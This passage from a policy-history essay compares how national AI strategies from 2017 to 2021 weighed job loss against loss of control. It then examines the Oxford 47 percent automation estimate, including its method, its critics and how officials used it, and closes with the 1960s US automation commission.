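The eight documents in the table come from large economies, but they are different kinds of document. China's State Council issued a full development plan. In France, the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani led a team that advised the government, and President Macron then announced the funding. Britain's 2018 document was a sector deal, an agreement between the government and the AI industry. India's was a discussion paper from NITI Aayog, the government's think tank, and the American one was a presidential order. The latest is the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021).

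| Document | Work | General AI or loss of control | Accidents and faults | Money or instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, July 2017 | Lifelong learning and retraining as jobs change | AI should stay safe and controllable | Tests for risk and uncertainty | Target of a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030 |
| France, March 2018 | One of six parts; a public laboratory on the future of work | Existential threats set aside as speculative | Experts to audit algorithms | €1.5 billion by 2022 |
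| Britain, April 2018 | Skills and retraining | Not a theme | A new centre for data ethics | Nearly £1 billion |
| India, June 2018 | Reskilling | Not a theme | Proposals on legal liability | Proposed research centres, no budget |
| Germany, November 2018 | A skills strategy; an observatory of AI at work | Covers only "weak" AI | Standards and audits | €3 billion by 2025 |
| EU, December 2018 | Skills and lifelong learning | Not a theme | Review of safety and liability law | Target of €20 billion a year, public and private |
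| United States, February 2019 | Training for workers | Not a theme | Technical standards, safe testing | Priority within existing research budgets |
| UK Government, September 2021 | Skills shortages, courses for adults | Takes the risk "seriously"; plans to assess it | Standards and independent checks | £2.3 billion spent on AI since 2014 |

All eight documents discuss work, but they focus mainly on training, often because employers could not find enough skilled people. In 2021 the UK government cited research showing that 69 percent of vacancies in AI and data science were hard to fill. A long passage on skills is therefore weak evidence that anyone feared job loss, as it is in the American federal documents.

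*Strategic AI Governance* (Tjondronegoro, 2024) lists the bodies behind the AI strategies of 14 leading countries. Only Germany's entry includes a labour ministry, which shared the work with the ministries for research and the economy. Most of the other strategies came from bodies responsible for science, industry or digital policy. This fits poorly with the idea that governments focused on job loss because labour departments were ready to deal with it. Labour departments could take up the subject, as Germany's did, but in most countries the job of the people drafting the national plan was to expand AI.

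Germany's government distinguished "strong" AI, which would match or exceed human intellect, from "weak" AI, which solves particular problems, and wrote its AI strategy for the weak kind. This was a sensible way to keep the plan practical, but it also meant that the government did not have to decide whether strong AI was dangerous.

Official documents treated accidents mostly as a legal and engineering question. NITI Aayog, for example, suggested that Indian courts judge harm from AI by negligence, so that a developer who had taken reasonable care would not automatically have to pay. Rules like this rely on someone being able to find the fault afterwards, compensate the victim and repair the system.

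### Larger samples

Eight documents are too few to establish a pattern. Before Daniel Schiff coded the American federal documents, he and three colleagues studied a wider collection in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021). They found 224 documents on AI ethics and kept 112, from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019. Governments and intergovernmental bodies had produced 54 of the 112. Two people read each document and scored it on 25 topics, giving 0 for an absent topic, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantial discussion. They then spent more than 40 hours meeting to settle their disagreements.

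Public bodies paid more attention to unemployment and economic growth than companies or non-profits did. General AI and existential threats, which the researchers counted as a single topic, were among the six least covered topics. Most documents that raised them called them uncertain or unrealistic, and therefore not a current priority.

So the contrast between the two fears is real, and it isn't peculiar to Washington. But unemployment did not come first overall. The five leading topics across the whole collection were social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability. (The sample contains only documents with a substantial discussion of ethics, in English or in translation, so it may understate purely economic worries.)

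In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 prominent guidelines and counted an issue only if it received at least a paragraph, except in very short texts. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of them. The future of employment appeared in eight, and about a third discussed military uses or an AI arms race.

Hagendorff also reported that none of the 21 documents discussed the danger of a malevolent general AI or existential threats. That can't be quite right, because his list includes the 2016 White House report, which has a passage on this, and the Asilomar Principles, in which AI researchers called for planning against catastrophic and existential risks. It also includes the charter of OpenAI, a company founded to build general AI. Perhaps he meant "malevolent" strictly, since few people who worry about general AI expect malice. A topic's absence from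 a table like his may only mean that the passage was short or that the coder defined the topic differently.

Faveri and Bhasin worked on a larger scale, but they asked a different question. They searched for strategies in 205 countries, found 95 countries that had one, and coded the 74 national documents that were public and in English. They recorded what governments wanted, how they meant to get it and which principles they professed:

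- 71 of the 74 supported national AI research.
- 68 endorsed the ethical use of AI.
- 61 aimed to build national capacity, and 59 to become a leader in AI.
- 23 had human rights among their goals, and 15 had national security.

This coding covers ambitions, so it doesn't measure how many governments expected job loss. It does show that fear of any kind had a small place in most strategies. Faveri and Bhasin warn that the low figure for national security may be misleading, because many countries have separate defence strategies.

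### The Lords committee of 2018

In *AI in the UK* (2018), the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence dismissed both a world without work and superintelligence in favour of more mundane risks, and wrote that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". Of the official documents, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the view that officials feared for jobs and dismissed superintelligence.

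The committee heard estimates that 10 to 50 percent of jobs in countries like Britain were at risk over the next 10 to 20 years. A witness from the call-centre industry, which employed just under a million people, expected its need for human staff to fall by 40 percent by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. Richard Susskind, who studies the future of the professions, thought many such predictions were "entirely unreliable". He argued that firms rarely automate a job by copying it task by task. They reorganise the work around the machine, so a list of the tasks machines can do is a poor guide to which jobs will be lost. Two other witnesses, Henrietta Moore and Olly Buston, also thought many of the predictions lacked evidence, but they still wanted the government to prepare for job losses.

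The committee added that people may keep doing a task for social or economic reasons even if it is technically easy to automate. It expected great change over the long run. Manufacturing's share of British workers had fallen from nearly 40 percent in 1901 to 9 percent in 2011. But the committee called the forecasts of jobs lost and created "inevitably speculative", and the White House had written something similar about the end of work.

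Still, after setting aside the extreme forms of both fears, the committee responded more strongly to job loss than to loss of control. It called a large public investment in skills "imperative" because of possible disruption in the job market, and it expected retraining to become a lifelong necessity. It proposed less for the milder risks related to loss of control. It asked the Law Commission to clarify whether existing law could deal with AI systems that malfunction and cause harm, since there was no agreement on this. It also wanted funders of AI research to require applicants to show they had thought about misuse.

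The committee introduced AI with a story that illustrates what it meant by "mundane". An ordinary person wakes up to news that a member of parliament says a damaging video of her is fake. The person later receives a fraudulent email that imitates their husband's or boyfriend's writing style, and then a warning of suspicious activity on their bank account. The helpful woman who answers the phone at the bank turns out to be software. The committee did not mention that a person presumably used to do that work.

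The omission of superintelligence drew at least one complaint the next day. The Entrepreneurs Network's blog post *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) sarcastically asked what sort of fantasist would fear such machines, and named Stephen Hawking. That is an appeal to a famous physicist rather than an argument, but it is a reminder that the committee must have known of the fear.

British ministers were calmer still about jobs. The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites an official estimate that about 7.5 percent of jobs were at high risk of automation. It also cites a World Economic Forum forecast that automation would displace 75 million jobs worldwide between 2018 and 2022 and create 133 million, a net gain of 58 million. A government that believed this forecast would have no reason to fear technological unemployment.

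The peers had complained that nobody had a clear sense of what AI would do to jobs. The ministers could point to funding, including £2.5 billion for a National Skills Fund. But much of the purpose was to get people back to work after the pandemic, so the sum is weak evidence of worry about AI. The ministers also said that several departments shared responsibility for planning for automation, and named four.

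### The European Parliament's resolution of 2017

Some politicians had warned of loss of control in official documents well before 2023. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg, drafted a report on robotics for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. She wrote that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades, and that if people did not prepare, they might lose the ability to control their own creation and perhaps to ensure the survival of the species.

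Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017 by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, after members had made the warning much shorter. They kept a statement that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term, but dropped the phrase "few decades" and the reference to the survival of the species. They did call it essential that people keep control over intelligent machines at all times. The kill switches mentioned in the law firm Dentons' summary reflect the same concern with human control, although an off switch on a factory robot falls far short of addressing Bostrom's concerns.

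The majority also cut the passages on jobs. Delvaux had wanted member states to seriously consider a basic income in case robots destroyed a great deal of work. Members replaced this with a request that the European Commission monitor employment trends. Delvaux later complained that the liberal and conservative groups had refused to take account of possible harm to the job market.

The majority seems to have disliked alarm in general and preferred questions that lawyers could settle, such as who pays when a robot injures somebody, so it is hard to read this as a choice of one fear over the other. The resolution was not binding in any case, since Parliament could ask the Commission to propose legislation but could not require it to.

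### The EU ethics guidelines

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the expert group that the European Commission set up in June 2018. Its 52 members published draft ethics guidelines that December and a final version in April 2019, and both contain a short passage on longer-term concerns.

In the main text of the draft, the experts gave three examples: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. At the time, they thought these very unlikely but potentially very harmful, and they wanted resources to reduce the uncertainty. In the final version, they put the examples in a footnote and remarked there that many people find them unrealistic. They no longer asked for resources, only for regular assessments.

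Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who belonged to the group, gave his account in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* when the final version came out. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the retailer Zalando, had spent months drawing up "red lines", things nobody should do with AI in Europe. The red lines included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and the use of AI that people can no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, members from industry would not accept the term, and the group published a list of "critical concerns" instead. He called the result ethics washing and accused his colleagues of several faults, including ignoring long-term risks.

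The two published versions partly support him. The experts did weaken the passage and prohibited nothing, but they kept a paragraph on long-term concerns, so "ignoring" is too strong. His explanation is harder to check. He had been on the losing side, and the experts admitted in the draft that they disagreed about the whole list of concerns, so some of them may simply have thought general AI too remote to mention. I don't expect published texts to settle this, but minutes of the meetings might.

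According to Hagendorff's coding, the EU guidelines did not discuss the future of employment at any length either, so job loss is very unlikely to have crowded out the long-term passage.

### The British sentence on general AI

The strongest exception was in the UK's national AI strategy of September 2021. Near the end, the government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" ("non-aligned" means misaligned) and the unforeseeable changes that it would mean for Britain and the world.

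Ministers had also discussed general AI in an earlier passage. They recalled that since the 1950s the great promises of AI had always remained about 20 years away, and allowed that general AI might sound like science fiction. They nevertheless wrote that concern about it was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field", citing a book by Stuart Russell, one of the best-known AI researchers, and the 2016 article in which Dafoe and Russell had defended Bostrom. Two years earlier, Hagendorff had written that the fear came mostly from people without technical experience and that "real" experts found strong AI rather absurd, a view that is hard to maintain given Russell's career alone.

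Two of the strategy's actions followed from the concern. The Office for AI, a small unit that coordinated policy between departments, would organise an assessment of long-term safety, including whether the government had enough technical expertise. Officials would also work with the security services, the military and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. The assessment went beyond what the Americans had recommended in 2016 because it covered the government's own ability to understand the danger as well as progress in the laboratories.

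Neither action had a sum of money attached. Elsewhere the government listed some of the £2.3 billion it had put into AI since 2014, including £250 million each for AI in the health service and for connected and self-driving vehicles. The work on catastrophic risks was among the tasks for the next 12 months "and beyond", after a consultation on copyright and a review of computing needs.

The ministers also seem to have been unsure what the danger was. They wrote that AI might transform the world "long before any system 'wakes up'", as though a dangerous system would have to be conscious, which Bostrom's argument does not require. Even so, they called the likely effect of full general AI "transformational" for almost every aspect of life. Of the eight plans, theirs came closest to treating loss of control as a serious possibility, and it was published 14 months before ChatGPT was released.

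### Rivals, weapons and surveillance

Before 2023, the AI danger that governments most often treated as transformative was losing to a rival. In the 2021 strategy, British ministers expected a shift in the "nature and distribution of global power". China's plan was to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Ritchie and colleagues attribute it partly to DeepMind's victory at Go. In the United States, Congress created a National Security Commission on AI, led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. In 2021 the commissioners reported that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They wanted federal spending on non-military AI research to double each year until it reached $32 billion, and they discussed export controls to keep important technology from China.

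No government proposed anything on this scale for workers displaced by AI, let alone for research on control. The remedy is also the opposite of what loss of control would suggest, since a country afraid of falling behind wants faster progress and light regulation. The commissioners themselves recommended caution about regulating. If one fear did distract governments from catastrophic AI risk, it was more likely fear of competition than fear of job loss, because competition gave them a reason to dislike delay and job loss did not.

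Some of this was ordinary industrial policy presented in national terms. Tjondronegoro summarises Radu's review of 12 strategies published up to February 2019, in which governments combined public money with industry's interests so closely that policies for the public good were hard to separate from policies for market dominance.

Autonomous weapons had their own diplomatic process. Government experts began formal talks at the United Nations in 2017, and the European Parliament called for an international ban in 2018. These weapons directly raise the question of whether a person controls the decision to kill. Britain avoided much of that question by defining autonomy narrowly. The Ministry of Defence counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which excluded a drone that picked its own targets by simpler means. The Lords committee pointed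 out that other countries used less demanding definitions and asked the ministry to change its own, but the ministry refused.

Officials treated these weapons as a grave legal and moral problem, but seldom as something that would transform society. They treated surveillance and discrimination the same way, though these concerns produced the toughest law. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that would forbid public authorities to score citizens for their social behaviour and put strict conditions on risky uses, such as software that sorts job applicants. The maker of a biased hiring program could be fined, whereas the official response to job losses was to offer people courses and advice. The proposal addressed harms to individuals from systems already on sale.

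By this standard, most governments did not treat job loss as transformative either. They expected a difficult adjustment, with more training and perhaps fewer routine jobs, and many expected employment to grow. The premise that job loss was the large AI risk governments acknowledged is therefore too broad. A more accurate claim is that, among the dangers that might one day affect nearly everyone, job loss was the one that most governments both named and had programmes for.

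### Strategies written since 2023

The change afterwards is easy to exaggerate. About two-thirds of the strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded date from 2022 or earlier, and their totals combine these with later ones. They report that by 2025 most large economies had revised their plans or were revising them. The revised plans give more weight to safety frameworks, but also to computing power, control over national data and the supply of skilled people, and they still include growth and innovation.

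Many newer AI strategies have little to do with the 2023 alarm about catastrophic risk. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, found that governments there present AI primarily as a means of development. Nigeria links it to the goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Attention to safety is uneven and mostly concerns near-term risks. These priorities may be reasonable for a country that is trying to catch up and has little say in how the most powerful systems are built. Still, they show that only some governments turned their attention to catastrophic risk.

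The change is easier to see in Britain, which created a public institute for AI safety in 2023. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), one peer said that no method existed to control AI systems smarter than people. He supported a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The speaker appears to have been Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 committee.

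## How the 47 percent estimate entered policy

Governments may have found job loss easier to plan for because the Oxford estimate rested on separate figures for occupations such as cashiers, paralegals and truck drivers, whom labour departments already counted. Nobody had similar figures for loss of control. The occupational detail doesn't prove that the estimate was sound or that it changed what governments did.

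### From 70 occupations to 702

The estimate began with expert opinion. Frey and Osborne went through 70 occupations with a group of machine-learning researchers, drawing on a workshop in Oxford's engineering department. They chose only occupations they felt confident about, and labelled each one 1 if the best computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. Cashiers, paralegals and taxi drivers got a 1, while surgeons, clergy and waiters got a 0.

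To get from 70 occupations to the whole economy, they used O*NET, a database funded by the US Department of Labor that describes occupations partly through surveys of the people who do them. They picked nine of its measures, which they thought captured what machines were bad at:

- perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces
- creativity: originality, and knowledge of the fine arts
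- social intelligence: perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

Most of the measures have a scale with examples. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates as fast as possible is medium, and open-heart surgery is high.

They then used a statistical method called a Gaussian process classifier. Imagine each occupation as a point in a space with nine dimensions, one for each measure. Every point has a hidden score, *f*, for how automatable the occupation is, and the method rests on the assumption that occupations close together have similar scores. There are endless smooth surfaces that the scores might form. The classifier gives most weight to those that agree with the 70 labels, and the weighted result supplies a score for every other occupation. A formula turns each score into a probability:

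*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. An occupation that resembles none of the 70 labeled occupations gets a probability close to 0.5, because the labels contain little information about it. The surfaces can also curve, so one measure might matter only when another is high, a pattern that a simple linear formula could not represent.

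Some results contradicted the experts. Waiters, labelled 0, scored 0.94, and surveyors, labelled 1, scored 0.38. Frey and Osborne welcomed this because they considered their own labels uncertain and expected the general pattern to correct some mistakes.

Finally, Frey and Osborne counted the jobs at each level of risk. The 702 occupations had about 138 million jobs in 2010, or 97 percent of American employment. They called an occupation high-risk if its probability of computerization was above 0.7 and low-risk if it was below 0.3. The high-risk group held 47 percent of employment, the low-risk group 33 percent and the middle group 19 percent.

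Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with a hundred random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not, it ranked the two correctly about nine times in ten. This is a good score, but it only measures agreement with the labels. If the experts were consistently wrong about accountants, the classifier would learn the same error. The university's own account of the research reasonably describes the test as showing that the results were "at least self-consistent".

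### Four occupations and a movable line

The headline figure also depends on the threshold for high risk. Suppose a town has 1,000 workers in four occupations. The probabilities below come from the 2013 paper, and the numbers of workers are invented.

| Occupation | Probability | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 0.009 | 300 |
| Delivery drivers | 0.69 | 300 |
| Carpenters | 0.72 | 250 |
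| Cashiers | 0.97 | 150 |

With the threshold at 0.7, the carpenters and cashiers count as high risk and the headline figure is 40 percent. For the same machines and jobs, the figure would be 70 percent if the threshold dropped to 0.65, which adds the drivers, and 15 percent if it rose to 0.75, which leaves only the cashiers.

Multiplying each probability by the number of workers and adding the results avoids the line. For this town, that gives about 535 jobs, or 54 percent. This figure is reasonable but means something different from the other three.

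The national estimate is steadier than the town's because it covers hundreds of occupations. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, a Melbourne Institute working paper, recalculated it without the self-employed. They got 48 percent with the high-risk line at 0.7, 53 percent at 0.65 and 46 percent at 0.75. Larger moves changed the figure more, to 64 percent at 0.5 and 31 percent at 0.9. They call the choice of line "necessarily arbitrary". A government could therefore have said that nearly a third of jobs were at high risk, or nearly two-thirds, without disputing any of the underlying probabilities.

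### What the estimate did not claim

Frey and Osborne estimated only what machines might become able to do over "some unspecified number of years", and wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of equipment, the law and public resistance, which also affect whether an employer buys a machine. They looked only at jobs that existed in 2010, so the estimate excludes new ones. The estimate is also not a forecast of unemployment, because every displaced worker might find other work.

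Frey and Osborne were not always this careful. They added "perhaps a decade or two" in the same paragraph as the "unspecified number of years", and suggested that readers could treat the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the high-risk jobs going relatively soon. They also described two waves of automation with a plateau in between, because most occupations had come out with either a high or a low probability. Coelli and Borland think this clustering was probably a side effect of the method. The formula tends to push probabilities towards 0 or 1, and the experts had labelled 37 of the 70 occupations automatable, which is close to an even split.

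Readers could reasonably take the 47 percent figure as a forecast, and Oxford itself encouraged them to. In December 2016 the Oxford Martin School told the public that 47 percent of jobs were at risk over the next two decades. When critics attacked the figure, Osborne and Frey replied in *Automation and the future of work* (2018) that their study "wasn't even a prediction". But the next year *Robot-proof* (2019), an Oxford Martin School article on the future of work, called it "a startling prediction".

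### How officials used it

The best-documented official use is in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Technology and Innovation* (2016), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, published that February. The council matched the Oxford probability for each occupation with the occupation's median hourly wage, sorted the occupations into three bands, and took the median probability in each:

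- less than $20 an hour: 0.83
- $20 to $40 an hour: 0.31
- more than $40 an hour: 0.04

In its discussion of robots and workers, the council used the separate scores, without quoting the 47 percent, to answer a question about inequality that Frey and Osborne had only touched on. Officials also highlighted the link between low wages and high risk in *2016 Economic Report of the President* (2016), the White House post that announced the volume.

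The council wrote that most economists thought mass technological unemployment unlikely, and that the pace of change was the greater concern. It reasoned that if an invention made half of all jobs obsolete the next year, the economy might take decades to return to full employment, as workers slowly retrained or retired. Large-scale unemployment would be much less likely if the same jobs disappeared over many decades. The Oxford estimate was close to one half but came with no reliable information about pace, so the council could not use it to decide which of these cases to prepare for.

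The 0.83 figure was soon misreported. A median of 0.83 means that half of the occupations in the lowest band have a probability at least that high. The Washington Examiner's *White House* (2016), a news story from the day of publication, reported it as an "83 percent chance" that robots would take over low-wage workers' jobs in the years ahead. By December the White House had made a different mistake in its own report on AI and jobs, writing that 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation. The title of the accompanying chart refers to the share of jobs, but its axis is labelled with the median probability, which is a different quantity. For example, three occupations of equal size with probabilities of 0.20, 0.83 and 0.95 have a median of 0.83, but two-thirds of their jobs are above the high-risk line.

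Within ten months, officials had lost track of what the number they were quoting meant. This probably did little harm, because the conclusion that low-paid workers were more exposed does not depend on the exact figure. But it suggests that officials cared more about having a figure for each wage band than about what the figure measured.

The University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects* lists many other uses. The university wrote it for a national assessment of research that helps to decide how public money is shared among universities, so it had every reason to present the influence as large. It describes these cases, among others:

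- The Bank of England's chief economist told the Trades Union Congress in 2015 that automation put up to 15 million British jobs and 80 million American ones at risk, based on the bank's own extension of the method.
- The German labour ministry commissioned a version for Germany, which looked at what individual employees do as well as at their occupations, and cited both studies in its "Work 4.0" white paper.
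- The World Bank combined the method with other data and found two-thirds of jobs in developing countries susceptible, though it expected low wages and slower adoption of technology to moderate the effect.
- The Taylor Review of working practices, commissioned by the British prime minister Theresa May, cited the paper in 2017 and treated automation as an area to watch.
- A House of Commons committee took evidence from Osborne in 2016, seven years before he spoke to Parliament about a much larger danger. He worried that new jobs might pay too little to replace the old ones. The committee asked the government for a strategy to help people keep learning new skills.

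The bank's American figure does not follow from the Oxford estimate, since 47 percent of 138 million jobs is only 65 million. The bank must have counted differently, perhaps by adding up probabilities, as in the second calculation for the town.

Being cited is a weak form of influence, and the university's claims are sometimes stronger than the evidence. It cites the Council of Economic Advisers' chapter as evidence that the research influenced American legislation of 2014, but the chapter contains no such claim. The council wrote that the wage data showed "the need for a robust training and education agenda", then described a workforce law that Obama had signed in July 2014 and TechHire, a training programme launched in March 2015. The law passed ten months after the Oxford paper appeared, so the paper could have influenced it, but the council was using the number to support policies that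 were already in place when it published its analysis.

The German ministry, too, was already responsible for work and was building a large programme around the future of work. In these cases the 47 percent estimate gave officials a better argument and perhaps a better audience. The BBC turned the scores into an online tool called "Will a robot take your job?", which had 1.3 million views on its first day. It is harder to find a policy that would not have existed without the estimate.

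### The re-estimates of 9 and 14 percent

The best-known rival figure came out in 2016. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, writing for the OECD, objected that machines take over tasks and that people in the same occupation may do different ones. One bookkeeper might spend all day entering invoices while another spends half of it advising clients. Arntz and her colleagues used an international survey in which workers reported their tasks, estimated how these tasks were related to the Oxford probabilities, and calculated a new probability for each worker. They concluded that only 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk. The White House later quoted this figure beside the 47 percent.

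The White House's estimate for driving jobs also took account of tasks. Frey and Osborne had given school-bus drivers a 0.89 probability of automation, but the White House estimated that only 30 to 40 percent of those jobs were at risk. The figures don't measure quite the same thing, but a department planning for displaced bus drivers would have reached very different conclusions depending on which it used.

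Osborne and Frey disputed the lower estimates, arguing that Arntz and her colleagues had considered workers' sex, education and income as well as their tasks. By that method, a female taxi driver with a PhD would count as less likely to lose her job to self-driving cars than a man who had driven a taxi for decades. Osborne and Frey also doubted that the work varied so much from one cashier to another, or from one truck driver to another. Farm labourers in 1900 had varied tasks too, they wrote, but nearly all of those in rich countries ended up with tractors.

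A later OECD study left out personal characteristics and estimated that 14 percent of jobs across member countries were at high risk, ranging from 6 percent in Norway to 33 percent in Slovakia. Much of the gap between 14 and 47 percent may come from setting the high-risk threshold at 70 percent. Another 32 percent of jobs in the OECD study had a probability of automation between 50 and 70 percent, just below the threshold, and the median job had a probability of 48 percent.

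The imaginary town shows how this can happen. Suppose a more cautious model gives the nurses a probability of 0.20, the drivers 0.55, the carpenters 0.60 and the cashiers 0.69. The average probability falls only from 54 to 48 percent, but the share of workers with a probability above 0.7 falls from 40 percent to zero.

Coelli and Borland, who criticized the Oxford estimate, also doubted the usual explanation for the lower 9 percent figure, that it reflected differences between workers in the same occupation. They thought it was lower mainly because the survey data grouped occupations into only 39 broad categories and covered a limited set of tasks, which hid much of the difference between occupations.

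Osborne and Frey also observed that both rival studies took their information about what machines could do from the same 70 labels. This should have worried everyone, including Osborne and Frey, because the estimates of 9, 14 and 47 percent each extended the same set of judgements from 2013 in a different way. A minister who saw the three figures side by side might have taken them for independent estimates.

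### The labels, and a test against real employment

Coelli and Borland therefore re-examined the labels. Accountants and auditors had been labelled automatable, although the official list of their tasks includes interviewing workers, advising managers and designing systems that automate bookkeeping. The experts had also assumed that any data a machine needed would be available, but Coelli and Borland pointed out that gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Of the 13 professional and technical occupations labelled automatable, 12 had average or above-average scores for gathering information.

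The dexterity measures also produced an unexpected result. Frey and Osborne had chosen them because they thought robots were clumsy, so people who work with their hands should have been safer from automation. But occupations that required more manual dexterity tended to have higher probabilities of automation. Frey and Osborne had noticed that dexterity was greater in the medium-risk and high-risk groups, but they did not investigate further. Coelli and Borland found the same pattern using simpler statistical methods, so they suspected that the labels were the cause.

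For their main test, they compared the Oxford probabilities with changes in American employment between 2013 and 2018 in 701 of the 702 occupations. They tested whether occupations with higher probabilities had grown more slowly than others, giving more weight to larger occupations. They did not test whether 47 percent of jobs had vanished, which Frey and Osborne had never claimed would happen by then.

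At first sight they had. The line that best fitted the data was roughly:

growth in employment (%) = 13.0 − 6.6 × *p*

On this line, an occupation with a cashier's probability of 0.97 would have grown by about 7 percent in five years, and one with a nurse's probability of 0.009 by about 13 percent. The difference was too large to be a likely accident. (Even the high-risk occupations had grown, by about 7 percent as a group.)

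Next, Coelli and Borland added a much simpler classification that economists had used since 2003, which sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are mainly mental or manual. Routine mental jobs, such as office and sales work, had grown by only about 1 percent, while the other three groups had grown by 11 or 12 percent. With this classification included, the effect of the Oxford probabilities shrank from 6.6 to 2.7 percentage points, and an effect that small could easily have arisen by chance. The probabilities had predicted job growth mainly because they gave high scores to clerical jobs, which economists already knew were growing slowly.

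Some individual predictions were far off. Frey and Osborne had given personal care aides a 0.74 probability of automation, but the number of aides rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million in the five years.

The test shows that a training agency in 2013 would have done about as well with the older categories, at least for the next five years. It does not show that the Oxford estimate was wrong about what machines would eventually be capable of, because five years is a short time for a claim with no deadline, and ageing populations can create work for carers whatever robots can do. Osborne and Frey's statement that they had made no prediction is only a partial defence. If the scores contain no information about timing, a five-year test can't refute them, but an agency also can't use them to decide which workers to help first.

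### The reappraisal after ChatGPT

Frey and Osborne returned to the question ten years later in a paper on generative AI, which produces text and images. *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* (Frey, 2023) summarised their view that AI had widened the scope of automation, especially for work that people can do remotely. But they expected work that relied on dealing with people in person to remain hard to automate, and companies to mostly keep a person involved because the models made things up. They also expected AI to spread more slowly in work such as driving, where mistakes are dangerous. In an article for the University of Oxford, they wrote that many jobs would be automated, "but not because of the latest wave of Generative AI". They expected the obstacles they had listed in 2013 to last for the foreseeable future unless there were major breakthroughs.

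Creativity has been a weaker obstacle to automation than Frey and Osborne thought. "The Future of Employment", their 2013 paper, gave writers a 0.038 probability of automation, developers of software applications 0.042 and mathematicians 0.047, all among the lowest on its list. Language models have since become good at all three kinds of work, but they threaten roofers, rated at 0.90, much less. These probabilities may yet look better than they do now, because they were for whole occupations, and a machine that proves theorems can't necessarily do everything a mathematician does. But the ranking was a poor guide to whose work AI would first become good at.

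Governments used the list to decide what people should learn. The Council of Economic Advisers concluded from it that displaced workers needed training, and cited as an example TechHire, which prepared people aged 17 to 29 for jobs in fields such as software development. That was sensible advice in 2016, and many of those people may have had good careers since, but AI can now do much of the work they were training for.

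### Why a date for general AI was harder to use

People who feared losing control of AI could also cite numbers, such as the 50 percent chance of general AI by 2040 from Müller and Bostrom's survey. Like the Oxford estimate, this figure was based on expert judgement.

Frey and Osborne avoided predicting when breakthroughs would happen. They recalled that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had said in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. They briefly considered the possibility of copying a whole human brain in software, which would have a vast effect on employment, but set it aside as unlikely within a decade or two. Their 47 percent estimate therefore left out the machines that Bostrom worried about.

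The two kinds of number differed most in what officials could do with them. Frey and Osborne used the government's standard occupation codes, so anybody could match their scores with official data on wages, education or employment in a particular state. The paper had no regional figures, but a governor with a list of local jobs could quickly calculate them. Costs were almost as easy to estimate. Retraining all 826,510 delivery drivers would cost about $5 billion at the White House's figure of about $6,000 a person.

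The year 2040 could not be combined with other information in this way. A research agency could have counted back from it to decide when to start work on control, but governments could not use it to decide whom to help, which region to help first or which existing programme to enlarge. It also came without the estimate that mattered, which was how likely general AI was to escape control.

The Oxford estimate made job loss easier to govern in the limited sense that officials could divide the problem into parts and estimate the cost of each. This advantage had little to do with the estimate's accuracy, since the calculation for delivery drivers is just as easy whether their true probability of automation is 0.69 or 0.2. It also depended on tables that labour departments had been compiling for decades, so the number is hard to separate from the institutions that used it.

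To measure the risk of losing control of AI, someone would first have had to decide what to count. Kentaro Toyama's licensing proposal would have been a start, because an agency could have listed the riskier computer systems, inspected them and budgeted for the inspectors.

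## The US automation commission of the 1960s as a precedent

Half a century before the 2016 White House report, the US National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress (the Automation Commission) conducted a large inquiry into what computers and automatic machines would do to society. Congress set it up mainly to deal with unemployment. If governments habitually turn fear of thinking machines into a question about jobs, the commission's inquiry should be an early example.

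### The alarm of the early 1960s

A recession pushed American unemployment to 7.1 percent by May 1961, and many people blamed machines. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes a February 1961 *Time* article, "The Automation Jobless", in which a business researcher ranked automation as the country's second most important problem, after peace. In his speech proposing to send a man to the moon, President Kennedy also asked Congress to train several hundred thousand workers, partly to replace skills that automation had made obsolete.

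*Automation Anxiety* (Akst, 2013) describes a photograph that *Life* magazine printed in 1963. It showed the Milwaukee-Matic, a machine tool controlled by punched paper tape, surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, which included the economist Robert Heilbroner and the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Johnson a memorandum. The three revolutions were in computer-controlled production, weapons and human rights. The committee thought machines would soon produce plenty with little human help, so jobs could no longer be the main way of distributing income. It wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right.

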